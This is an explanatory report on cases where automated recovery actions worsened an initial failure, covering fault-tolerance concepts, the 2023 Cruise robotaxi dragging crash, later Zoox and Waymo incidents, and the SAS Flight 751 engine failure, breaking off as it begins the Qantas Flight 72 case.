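# When automated recovery adds harm after an initial failure

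## What a recovery action is and when the harm it does counts as secondary

A delivery robot clips a kerb, loses the signal from one of its wheel sensors and stops where it is, as its designers intended. Stopping on an empty pavement only makes a parcel late, but stopping on a railway crossing could do far more harm than the knock against the kerb.

Engineers build recovery actions into many machines and programs that run without constant supervision. Driverless cars pull over, servers restart, flight computers switch to a spare sensor, and software agents retry failed commands. Engineers include these actions because they usually help. This report covers cases in which they did not help and a different response would have prevented an injury or a loss.

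An *initial failure* is the first error, fault or collision that a system responds to, whatever caused it. A *recovery action* is what the system does by itself, after detecting the initial failure, to limit the failure's effects or resume its task. *Secondary harm* is harm that a stated alternative to the recovery action would have avoided. For the robot, the knock and the lost signal are the initial failure, and the stop is the recovery action. A collision on the crossing would be secondary harm if the stated alternative is to roll on another two metres.

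### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers use the words "failure", "error" and "fault" more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

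Suppose a recipe card misprints a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon. The misprint is the fault, and it lies dormant until somebody bakes from the card. The over-salted dough is the error, and the failure occurs when the loaf is served. A cook who tastes the dough and throws it out removes the error before it causes a failure, but the misprint remains and will spoil the next batch too.

*An Introduction to Software Engineering and Fault Tolerance* (2010) separates error handling, which repairs the system's state, from fault handling, which removes the cause. Fault handling is usually more disruptive, since part of the system typically has to stand idle during the work. A recovery action that deals only with the error leaves the fault in place, where it can cause another error. Because one component's failure is a fault for any component that depends on it, a botched recovery can start the sequence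 of fault, error and failure again elsewhere in the system.

These terms are used differently in different fields. NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) defines *error* as the gap between the desired and the estimated state of a system. It also distinguishes failure *response*, which is meant to keep or regain control, from failure *recovery*, which restores the functions that the system's goals require. "Recovery action" as defined above covers both, and "initial failure" covers faults and errors as well as failures, because a system may respond at any point in the chain from fault to failure.

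### The recovery loop

Spacecraft engineers have worked out the anatomy of these responses in some detail. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, treat fault management as a control loop laid over the ordinary controls. It monitors whether those controls work and, if they do not, tries to bring the system back to a controllable state. Their account runs from detection to response. With a final check added, the loop has five steps:

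1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Diagnose what it is and where.
3. Select a response.
4. Act.
5. Check the result, then finish, go round again or hand over to a person.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their individual chances. If detection, diagnosis, selection and action each succeed 95% of the time when the previous step has succeeded, all four succeed only about 81% of the time.

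A detection system can miss a real failure, in which case the rest of the loop never runs, or respond to one that does not exist. An alarm threshold set closer to normal readings catches more real failures but also produces more false alarms, so designers must trade one error against the other. The sensors and software behind the alarm can also break. Johnson and colleagues conclude that fault management "adds new failure scenarios" to a system, because it adds mechanisms that can themselves fail. They still expect a good design to prevent much more loss than it causes, but they subtract the losses from false alarms when they calculate the benefit.

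When a system makes a wrong diagnosis, it treats a problem it does not have and leaves the real one to continue. The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023 is a case of recovery after a wrong diagnosis. If the symptoms fit three components equally well and the system can act on only one, it will choose wrongly two times in three. If the system reaches no diagnosis, it usually does not respond, though nuclear plant operators might shut down the plant over unexplained symptoms rather than risk an explosion.

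Selecting a response is the least understood step. Johnson and colleagues know of no theory for measuring how well a system does this, beyond the probability that it picks the right response. A bad choice can take a healthy spare part out of use while the failure spreads. They add that the problem is far more complex when nobody knows the possible actions in advance.

The NASA handbook defines *time to criticality* as the interval between a failure and the point at which its effects irrevocably compromise the system's purpose. The entire recovery loop has to finish within that interval, so a slow diagnosis can cause a recovery action to fail when it would have worked a moment earlier.

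Checking whether each action worked can save a recovery. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, one of a spacecraft's actuators, the devices that turn commands into movement, does not respond. The software switches to a spare actuator and waits, but nothing happens. It switches to spare control electronics and waits again, and still nothing happens. Then it switches flight computers, and the actuator works. Without a check after the first switch, the loop would have ended with the fault still in place. But every wait takes time, and two of the three switches replaced equipment that had nothing wrong with it. Handing over to a person also takes time, because the person has to understand the situation while the failure continues.

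### Scripted and improvised recovery

In a *scripted recovery*, the designers fix the action in advance for a given trigger. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes one for self-driving cars. When the car meets a situation that needs the driver, it notifies the driver and gives them ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not react, the car flashes its emergency lights, slows down and eventually stops.

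Engineers can test a script like this against its trigger before anyone relies on it, but its weak point is the list of triggers. Avižienis and colleagues call the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique its *coverage*, and they attribute poor coverage to flaws in the recovery mechanism and to faults in operation that differ from the ones the designers assumed. A script may therefore run as written and still be the wrong response to the fault that occurred.

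An *improvised recovery* is one that an AI agent (a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools and acting on their results) chooses for itself when the error occurs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) give an example from a flight search in *When to Intervene?*. The agent clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It recognised the mistake at the next step. Three steps after that, with no designer's rule for this slip to follow, it reopened the airline's site to resume the query.

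Recoveries of this kind are common. Across 1,259 recorded runs on computer and web tasks, Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors, and the agents resolved 725 of them without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on one set of tasks and three on the other, and the longest took 78. On tasks that both models attempted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64.4%, so current models may well do better. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators could find no point at which the agent recognised its error, so the five steps of the loop are not always visible in an agent's record. The study counts an error as recovered once the local problem is gone, and does not measure what else the agent changed or damaged while recovering. These figures are therefore evidence that improvised recovery often works, but they don't show how often it adds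 harm.

Scripts and agents both use retries and rollbacks. A *retry* repeats the failed operation in the hope that the cause has passed. It suits intermittent faults, and getting the same error again suggests that the fault is not intermittent. A *rollback* restores an earlier saved state, on the assumption that it was sound. To find out beforehand how either will behave, engineers use *fault injection*, which means causing failures on purpose in a test and observing the response.

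### Worse than what?

A recovery action makes things worse only in comparison with something else the system could have done, such as doing nothing, stopping, or asking a person. Whether the action counts as harmful can depend on which alternative we compare it with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) includes this comparison in its definition of harm, which requires specifying a default action that need not be "do nothing".

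Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car on a highway that detects a stationary car ahead eight seconds before impact. Because the standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react, the car does not alert him and steers into the safety fence, injuring him. Had the car carried on, he and the other driver would both have suffered much more severe injuries. Bob's outcome can be scored as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

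| Stated alternative to the fence | Bob's score under the alternative | Bob's score with the fence | Effect of choosing the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | Better by 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, who swerves clear | 1 | 0.5 | Worse by 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, who reacts too late | 0 | 0.5 | Better by 0.5 |

The fence causes secondary harm only if an alert would have let Bob swerve clear. Bob says that it would have. The manufacturer had limited the system to two options, the fence or no intervention, and on that list the fence is plainly the better one. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the quarrel; their aim is to locate it, and it turns out to lie in the list of options and in a claim about Bob's driving. That claim need not be all or nothing. If Bob, once alerted, would escape unhurt with probability *p* and otherwise hit the stationary car, his expected score is *p*, and the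 alert beats the fence only when *p* is above one half. (How a system should weigh such odds before it acts is a question for the section on deciding whether to act.)

The formal definition is subtler than the table. An action harms a person if the outcome falls below a default level of well-being and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the fence harms him even when the alternative is doing nothing. This is because the causal test may hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car, and without the fence he would then have been unhurt. But the harm is not strict, since doing nothing would in reality have led to the worse crash. Secondary harm is closer to strict harm because it concerns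 the whole outcome, and avoiding a worse injury counts in the recovery's favour.

Causing harm and adding secondary harm differ when the alternative would have been equally bad. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. Most people would say that the heart attack harmed him, and the formal definition also counts it as harm. Similarly, if a machine's recovery action injures a worker whom the original fault was about to injure just as badly, the action caused an injury but added no secondary harm compared with doing nothing. Secondary harm measures how much harm another response would have prevented, which designers need to know, but it is a poor test of causation or blame.

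The choice of baseline can also decide whether an action counts as harmful before anyone looks at the facts. *Counterfactual harm* uses a default action as the baseline, and Beckers and colleagues object to it for this reason. Suppose a doctor prescribes what the clinical guidelines recommend and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. The same problem arises with scripted recovery. If the approved script is the baseline, following it faithfully can never count as making anything worse. The alternative stated as the baseline therefore has to be something other than what the system did.

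### Own error, false alarm and another's harm

Which alternative is fair depends a good deal on how the problem began. The cases in later sections include all three origins described here, and each is labeled with its origin.

In an *own error* case, the system responds to its own mistake, as the agent in the flight search did. Doing nothing would usually leave the mistake in place, so comparing the recovery action with stopping or asking a person is often more informative.

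In a *false alarm* case, a faulty sensor reports a hazard that does not exist. Doing nothing would have caused no harm, unless the faulty sensor did damage in some other way. Compared with doing nothing, all the harm from the response is secondary. This judgment relies on hindsight, though. At the time, the system had only the reading, and a design that ignored every doubtful reading would miss real hazards.

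The third label, *another's harm*, applies when somebody or something else began the damage and the system responded to it. Courts have long dealt with human versions of this. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) starts from a distinction in negligence law between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. According to Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a barristers' summary, a Mr Kendall had been trying to warn other vehicles after an accident on black ice. He stopped after the police came, the police left, and a further crash on the same ice killed someone. The claimants argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if they had never arrived. Later drivers lost a warning compared with that alternative, but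 lost nothing compared with a road where nobody had been giving warnings. The court held that the police owed the victim no duty.

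## Recovery after a wrong diagnosis: the Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. The empty car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. Its software detected the collision but misidentified which side of the car had been hit, so it carried out the manoeuvre that Cruise had chosen for a different kind of collision.

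A human driver hit the woman first. She had entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan struck her, carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. This makes the crash a case of *another's harm*, but the Cruise car then hit her too, and that second collision is the initial failure its software responded to.

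An unusual amount of detail is public because Cruise failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and California suspended its driverless permit. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent attached. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines in the two documents and draws safety lessons that were outside the scope of both investigations. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Cruise said that its own analysis had found the same causes as Exponent's, but both analyses drew on Cruise's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

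### Nine seconds

The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is in the next lane at 17.6 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 21.5 feet from the point of contact. |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and a slight turn to the right. |
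| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software infers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a full stop. |
| 1.83 | The car moves forward again. |
| 3.8 | Traction control cuts in as her body resists the car's motion. |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to stop. |
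| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

There is a separate dispute about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking commanded 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just in time to avoid her, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. At a lower speed, the car would have had more time to react.

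Either way, the car was standing still at 1.78 seconds, so the natural alternative to the pullover was to stay there. By then two vehicles had hit the pedestrian and one had run over her, so she would still have been badly hurt. But she would not have been dragged, and apparently the rear wheel would not have come to rest on her legs. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

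### How a frontal collision became a side impact

The first step of the recovery loop, detection, worked. Cruise's collision detection system registered the contact, then estimated how severe it was and which stopping manoeuvre should follow, based partly on what kind of object the car had hit and which part of the car the object had touched.

The system handled the first input conservatively. It sorted objects into only two groups. One was for motor vehicles and other large objects, and the other was for *vulnerable road users*, meaning people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Cruise's engineers had also put every unidentified small object into the second group. The software had been losing and regaining track of the pedestrian since the Nissan hit her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It still braked for the "occupied space"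 ahead and treated whatever it had hit as a possible person.

The second input was wrong. To work out where an impact occurred, the system looked up the tracked object's position just before contact. It relied on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but at that range the car's body hid most of the woman from the sensors. Only one raised leg was visible, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, so the system concluded that something had struck the side of the car.

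Exponent therefore distinguishes between the system's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian and its error about her position. The lost classification did not contribute to the second movement, because the system would have responded the same way to a pedestrian and to an unidentified object. The false position did contribute, so software that was better at recognising pedestrians, but no better at locating them beside the bumper, would still have pulled forward.

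Exponent found no evidence that any hardware had failed or that a software fault had contributed. Koopman calls this kind of weakness a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the system works as built but its design is inadequate for the situation. It is also an example of what Avižienis and colleagues call poor coverage, because Cruise had scripted a response to hitting a pedestrian, but not to hitting one who was already lying on the ground.

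### Why the software selected a pullover

The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person. But the system had inferred a side impact, for which the programmed response was an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, the stable stopped state that a driverless vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue. California's regulations describe it as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters automatically when, for example, its driving system fails. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the engineering standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Moving out of traffic lowers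 the chance that another vehicle will hit the car, but it does not protect a person under the car and can injure them.

The car did not need to pull over, because it had already stopped in a place that met the location requirement for the manoeuvre. It was in the outermost traffic lane, with the Nissan on its left and a bike lane behind flexible posts on its right. But the software's map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car to find another. Exponent calls the mistaken diagnosis of a side impact the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, correcting the diagnosis alone would have kept the car still, and correcting the map alone probably would have too.

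The outcome also reflected Cruise's design, not just bad luck with two errors. Map errors are inevitable, and Koopman argues that any such system has to be robust to them. Cruise had also chosen, independently of either error, to let the car drive on after a side impact with something the software was treating as a person. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a shorter account of the crash, Koopman (2024) calls it problematic to program a car to move after any impact that may have involved a pedestrian. Even a correctly diagnosed side impact can leave someone lying next to the wheels.

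### The evidence of a trapped person

The pause between the two movements lasted about a twentieth of a second. By the end of it, the car already held several pieces of evidence that a person might be underneath:

- The software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute, up to the moment when a vehicle a few feet away hit her. A camera had recorded that impact. She had then dropped out of reliable tracking, and something unidentified had appeared directly in the car's path.
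- The front wheel had ridden over something, which triggered the anti-lock brakes.
- A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs, and went on showing them until the car came to its final rest. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The anti-lock event alone is weak evidence, since hard braking on a slippery road can also cause one. But the software had lost track of a pedestrian beside the car, so it should have given the event more weight. Koopman suggests that the software needs a way to account for people who drop out of tracking, since someone a car has just knocked down is probably still nearby. He also infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a vehicle. If so, such training could have helped even without more sensors, because the side camera already had the pedestrian in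 view.

Exponent compared the car with a human driver and concluded that an alert driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Not knowing what the car had hit would have been reason enough to stay put and look, even for a driver who had not identified a frontal collision or seen the pedestrian's legs.

There was more evidence once the car was moving. Traction control activated at 3.8 seconds, two seconds into the pullover, but the car continued the manoeuvre. A monitor for faults in the car itself ended it. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and as the difference grew, the software entered one of the degraded modes Cruise had defined for malfunctions. Exponent says this mode triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's documentation provides for a gradual one, which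 is consistent with the three seconds the car took to stop.

The car performed two recovery actions in nine seconds, each based on a wrong diagnosis. It pulled over in response to a side impact that had not happened, then stopped in response to an apparent malfunction. The final stop limited the damage. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because its program allowed it to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. Stopping helped despite the wrong diagnosis because it was right under either explanation of the wheel slip, whereas driving forward was safe only if nobody was in the way.

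### Why the remote operators were too late

Cruise employed remote assistance staff in Arizona, several hundred miles away. They stepped in only when a car sent a request for help, and they did not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Koopman says the car sent such a request after the collision, but its software began the pullover without waiting for an answer.

The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and one operator reported that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Five seconds after the impact, the dragging could have lasted three seconds, and the wheel-speed monitor would intervene less than a second later. The operators also seem to have received the pictures with a slight delay. A person who needed even two seconds to understand the scene and send a command could hardly have stopped the car sooner than the monitor did. If the car had stayed still until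 someone replied, a five-second connection would have been quick enough.

### The case for pulling over, and the case for waiting

Cruise had sensible reasons to move a car after a collision. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states the aim as minimising "safety risks and other disruption". Other drivers may hit a car stopped in a live lane or swerve around it into someone else, and the stopped car can delay an ambulance. Many collisions are also minor, with nobody near the wheels.

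Before the crash, San Francisco's emergency responders had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work, and in August 2023 a line of stationary Cruise cars had clogged streets in North Beach. Koopman suggests that this criticism may explain why the car pulled over so promptly, though the redacted reports give no reason for the design beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

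He responds to the case for pulling over by arguing that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a detected collision, even under public pressure to clear the road. It should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it. His reason is that the aftermath of a collision can vary so much that a planner that handles ordinary traffic well may rarely have encountered a street with an injured person lying near the car.

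In this crash, the car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over could remove almost no traffic risk, and waiting several seconds would have done little harm. On a fast road with traffic coming up behind, waiting could be much more dangerous, and Koopman's rule would be harder to defend if remote staff took minutes to reply. The number of remote staff is also limited. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has described robotaxis blocking one another in the street, and warns of spiralling delays when requests for help exceed what remote staff can handle.

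A remote operator might also have misjudged the situation. The Quinn Emanuel report quotes notes from the morning after the crash, in which a Cruise manager prepared to tell regulators that remote assistance had characterised the event as a "minor collision", for which a pullover was permissible. If an operator had reached that view within seconds and approved the manoeuvre, waiting for approval would not have protected the pedestrian. But according to an employee's interview notes, one operator had seen the pedestrian flung onto the car's bonnet and could see and hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the operators, so the contradiction remains unresolved. Human confirmation would probably have helped here, but only if the operator had a clear view around the wheels and a duty to check it before letting the car move.

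Many ordinary cars have a much simpler automatic response to a crash, called *automatic post-collision braking*. When the crash sensors detect a serious impact, the car brakes by itself so that it does not roll into a second collision while the driver is stunned or injured. The driver can usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator. The system depends only on whether a serious crash has happened, so the car still brakes even if it misidentifies which side was hit. The Cruise car's braking to its first stop served much the same purpose, but its pullover also depended on where the person was, where the lane ended, and whether the path ahead was clear.

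### The recall and what it changed

The day after the crash, Cruise told its crisis team that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The engineers asked whether the company should ground the fleet until they could improve detection of people close to or under a car. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit.

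In November Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving system, covering driverless software from a two-year period. The company said the defect was that the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still, in particular after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

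Cruise's fleet had driven just over five million miles in total, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. If such collisions happened at random an average of once every 10 million miles, a fleet would have about a 39% chance of at least one in its first five million. At once every 100 million miles, the chance would be about 5%. One crash is not enough to establish which rate is right, but it fits the more frequent end of Cruise's range better. Either rate would look tiny for a single car, but a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year could expect between one and ten such collisions annually.

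Cruise's remedy was to update the collision detection system. Cruise said a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash, but the recall report does not explain how the updated system distinguishes a person on the ground from a true side impact. As described, the update corrects the diagnosis but does not stop a car from pulling over by itself after other collisions with people, the practice Koopman objects to. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. The company later left the robotaxi business, NBC Miami reported.

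### Moving after a collision in 2025 and 2026

A robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, later showed a similar weakness. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into the unoccupied car in San Francisco and fell next to it with minor injuries. According to Carrier Management (2025), the car then began to move but stopped again without touching the rider. Zoox suspended its operations on public roads for a review and recalled 270 vehicles.

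Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect much like Cruise's. When a car was stationary, moving at less than half a metre per second or about to set off, and someone was lying right beside it, the software could in rare cases stop detecting that person and let the car resume its journey. Zoox considered the risk absent at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. The Cruise car also alerted remote staff, but this gave no protection because the car did not wait for them. Zoox's update does more than alert staff, as it improves the tracking of people nearby and prevents the car from moving when someone is close.

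The robotaxi company Waymo tells riders and bystanders that its cars may continue driving after a crash to reach a safe place to stop, depending on the severity of the crash and "other factors". Its guidance, *What to do after a collision*, does not say whether a car must always stay still after hitting a pedestrian, or whether a person must approve the movement.

The best-documented recent example ended well. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from between stopped vehicles near her school, and a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit her. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes what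 happened next. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived.

That is roughly the sequence Koopman recommends, in which a person is involved before the car moves again. It was also an easier case than the San Francisco crash, because the girl had got up and walked away from the car in plain view. The NTSB has not yet said whether the Waymo software would have kept the car still without the agent, or whether the car was free to pull over and happened not to.

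## Recovery logic designed for a single fault: SAS Flight 751 and Qantas Flight 72

The Cruise car made the wrong manoeuvre because its software had misjudged where the pedestrian was. Recovery software can also do harm when it responds to a real problem exactly as designed, if its designers assumed that only one fault would occur at a time. In 1991, a system meant to keep an airliner flying after it lost one engine helped destroy both. In 2008, flight software that had just discarded a false sensor reading accepted another 1.2 seconds later, and the aircraft pitched down hard enough to throw passengers against the ceiling.

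### Why an airliner restores thrust by itself

Many airlines cut engine power after take-off to reduce noise. The cut can be so deep that, if one engine then fails, the aircraft will descend unless somebody restores power on the other. McDonnell Douglas built a system, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR), into its twin-engined MD-80 series to do this automatically, because the crew would already be busy. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81 Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 751, OY-KHO*, the system was certified in March 1983 and then became standard equipment, even for airlines that did not use the quieter take-off, such as Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS).

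ATR armed itself, without any action by the pilots, when three conditions held:

- The flight guidance system was in take-off mode.
- The aircraft was more than 350 feet above the ground.
- Both engines were running below go-around thrust, the high setting that pilots use to climb away from an abandoned landing.

Once armed, ATR compared the engines' *engine pressure ratios* and the speeds of their large front fans. The engine pressure ratio is an engine's outlet pressure divided by its inlet pressure, and is a measure of thrust. ATR activated when the pressure ratios differed by at least 0.25 and the fan speeds differed by at least 7% in the same direction. Requiring both differences made it less likely that one bad gauge would trigger the system.

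ATR then switched the autothrottle, which moves the throttle levers by motor, from holding the levers still to pushing them forward. The levers advanced until one engine reached the pressure ratio for go-around thrust. That target rose as the aircraft climbed, so the levers kept moving. No warning light came on. The pilots could tell this was happening only from a changed abbreviation on a small display, a different lit button and the movement of the levers.

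### Seventy-eight seconds after take-off

An SAS MD-81 landed at Stockholm on the evening of 26 December 1991 with very cold fuel in its wings, and clear ice formed on the wings' upper surfaces overnight. In the morning a mechanic felt part of one wing, found slush but no ice, and had the aircraft sprayed with de-icing fluid. He did not check for clear ice afterwards. The MD-81's engines sit on the rear fuselage, behind the wings. As Flight 751 lifted off for Copenhagen with 129 people aboard, ice broke off the wings, flew into both engines and dented their fan blades.

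The dents led to *surging*, in which the compressor can no longer push air into the combustion section against the pressure there, and the airflow suddenly reverses. Repeated surges usually stop if the pilot reduces power enough, but adding power makes them stronger.

The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. It measures time from when the captain raised the nose for take-off.

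The right engine first surged at 25 seconds. Its pressure ratio dropped to 1.657 while the left engine's was 1.943, a difference of 0.286, and the fan speeds differed by 19.4 percentage points. Both differences exceeded the thresholds, and ATR activated about a second later. The throttle levers began to move slowly forward at 35 seconds.

In the cockpit, the surges felt like repeated heavy braking. The first officer suspected a compressor stall, but the captain had trouble reading the instruments because the aircraft was shaking and the digits were changing quickly. At 43 seconds, the captain pulled the right lever back by about 10% of its travel. ATR had already pushed it forward by about 7%, so it ended up only 3% below its original position. As soon as he let go, the autothrottle started pushing it forward again. The Board could not establish whether the full 10% reduction would have stopped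 the surging.

At 64 seconds the left engine also began to surge, but the pilots never noticed. Its lever was by then at 89% of its travel. The right engine broke up at 76 seconds, after surging for 51 seconds. The left engine broke up two seconds later, after surging for only 14 seconds, because it was running at higher power and the surges put more force on it.

The Automatic Reserve Thrust System, which worked independently of ATR, probably also contributed in the last few seconds. It sent extra fuel to both engines when one fan slowed far below the other. The Board thinks it activated as the right engine ran down, and that the extra fuel may have hastened the failure of the left one. This system, too, was meant for an aircraft with one failed engine and one healthy one.

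The aircraft was now in cloud at about 3,300 feet with no thrust. The crew glided it to a landing in a field, where the fuselage broke into three pieces. Everyone survived, though eight people were seriously injured.

### Why damage to both engines defeated the design

The MD-80's autothrottle had a single clutch, so it moved both throttles together. ATR could not raise the healthy engine's power without also advancing the failed engine's throttle. According to the FAA, the designers accepted this because they assumed that advancing a failed engine's throttle would not endanger the aircraft.

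The assumption is sound for an engine that has stopped, since there is nothing left to damage. But a surging engine is still running, and more fuel raises its temperature and intensifies the surges. When the FAA approved ATR, it did not foresee that a surge could activate the system and increase power to the surging engine.

On Flight 751, both engines had damaged fan blades. The left engine had kept working at its original setting, but ATR increased its thrust beyond what it could sustain. If only the right engine had been damaged, ATR might still have been worth having. It could have ruined an engine that the crew might have saved by throttling back, but it would also have ensured that the left engine gave enough thrust to climb.

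The damage also made ATR advance the throttles further than it would have with healthy engines. It moved the levers forward until the pressure ratio reached a target, and a damaged fan produces a lower ratio at a given throttle setting. In terms of the recovery loop, ATR checked whether thrust had reached the target, but not whether the engines could withstand the extra throttle.

The crash is a case of *another's harm*, since ice began the damage. The natural comparison is with leaving the throttles alone. The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation concluded that the left engine would probably not have surged if the original thrust had been maintained. The right engine could probably have kept running if the crew had reduced its power sufficiently, and the aircraft could then have returned to land. ATR therefore probably caused both the loss of the left engine and the forced landing.

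### How much of the accident the investigators put down to ATR

The Board nevertheless attributed the accident to SAS's inadequate instructions and routines for removing the ice. It listed two contributory causes: the pilots had not been trained to identify and stop engine surges, and ATR had increased the power without their knowledge.

This ranking is compatible with the Board's view that the engines would probably have survived without the extra thrust. A response can account for most of the damage and still rank below the original cause. Ice in the engines would have been dangerous on any aircraft, and the airline was responsible for preventing it.

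Nobody at SAS appears to have known that ATR existed. The manufacturer's manuals described it, but one placed the description under a heading about thrust cutbacks for noise abatement, a procedure SAS did not use. The name "Automatic Thrust Restoration" did not appear in the manuals until 1992. The Board still held that SAS should have learned of ATR by reading the manuals carefully, because every operator has a duty to know them.

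The US National Transportation Safety Board was more critical of the crew. In a letter that the Swedish report reproduces, its representative argued that the pilots' response contributed to the accident. The first item on the checklist for engine surging was to switch off the autothrottle, which would have disabled ATR. But when the Swedish investigators tried the procedure in a simulator, reaching that item took about as long as the engines had lasted, so the checklist offered little protection.

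The American letter also argued, more convincingly, that airline pilots know to pull back the throttle of a surging engine, and that the first officer had recognised the surge. But the captain did pull the throttle back, and ATR had already undone most of the reduction. He may also have had reason to be cautious, because airlines had told pilots not to act in haste when an engine malfunctioned after a crew shut down the wrong engine near Kegworth in England in 1989.

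The FAA responded in 1992 with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators. It required the flight manual to tell crews facing a surge during take-off to disengage the autothrottle, reduce thrust on the affected engine and shut it down if the surging continued. The directive did not change the system itself. The Swedish Board wanted operators to be able to deactivate ATR as well. Its proposal seems safer for an airline that never used the quiet take-off, because it had less need of ATR. On Flight 751, the left engine began to surge only 39 seconds after the right one, which would have left a crew little time to recognise the problem and find the autothrottle switch.

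### How the A330 filtered out a bad reading

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. On the aircraft, an Airbus A330, computers translate the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. Those computers use the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and lowering the nose corrects this. A falsely high reading can therefore make the computers lower the nose when the wing is not close to stalling.

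As Flight Safety Australia's *beast in the machine* (2025) describes, three separate units process raw measurements from the sensors and supply airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data to three flight control computers. For angle of attack, the computers used the three values as follows:

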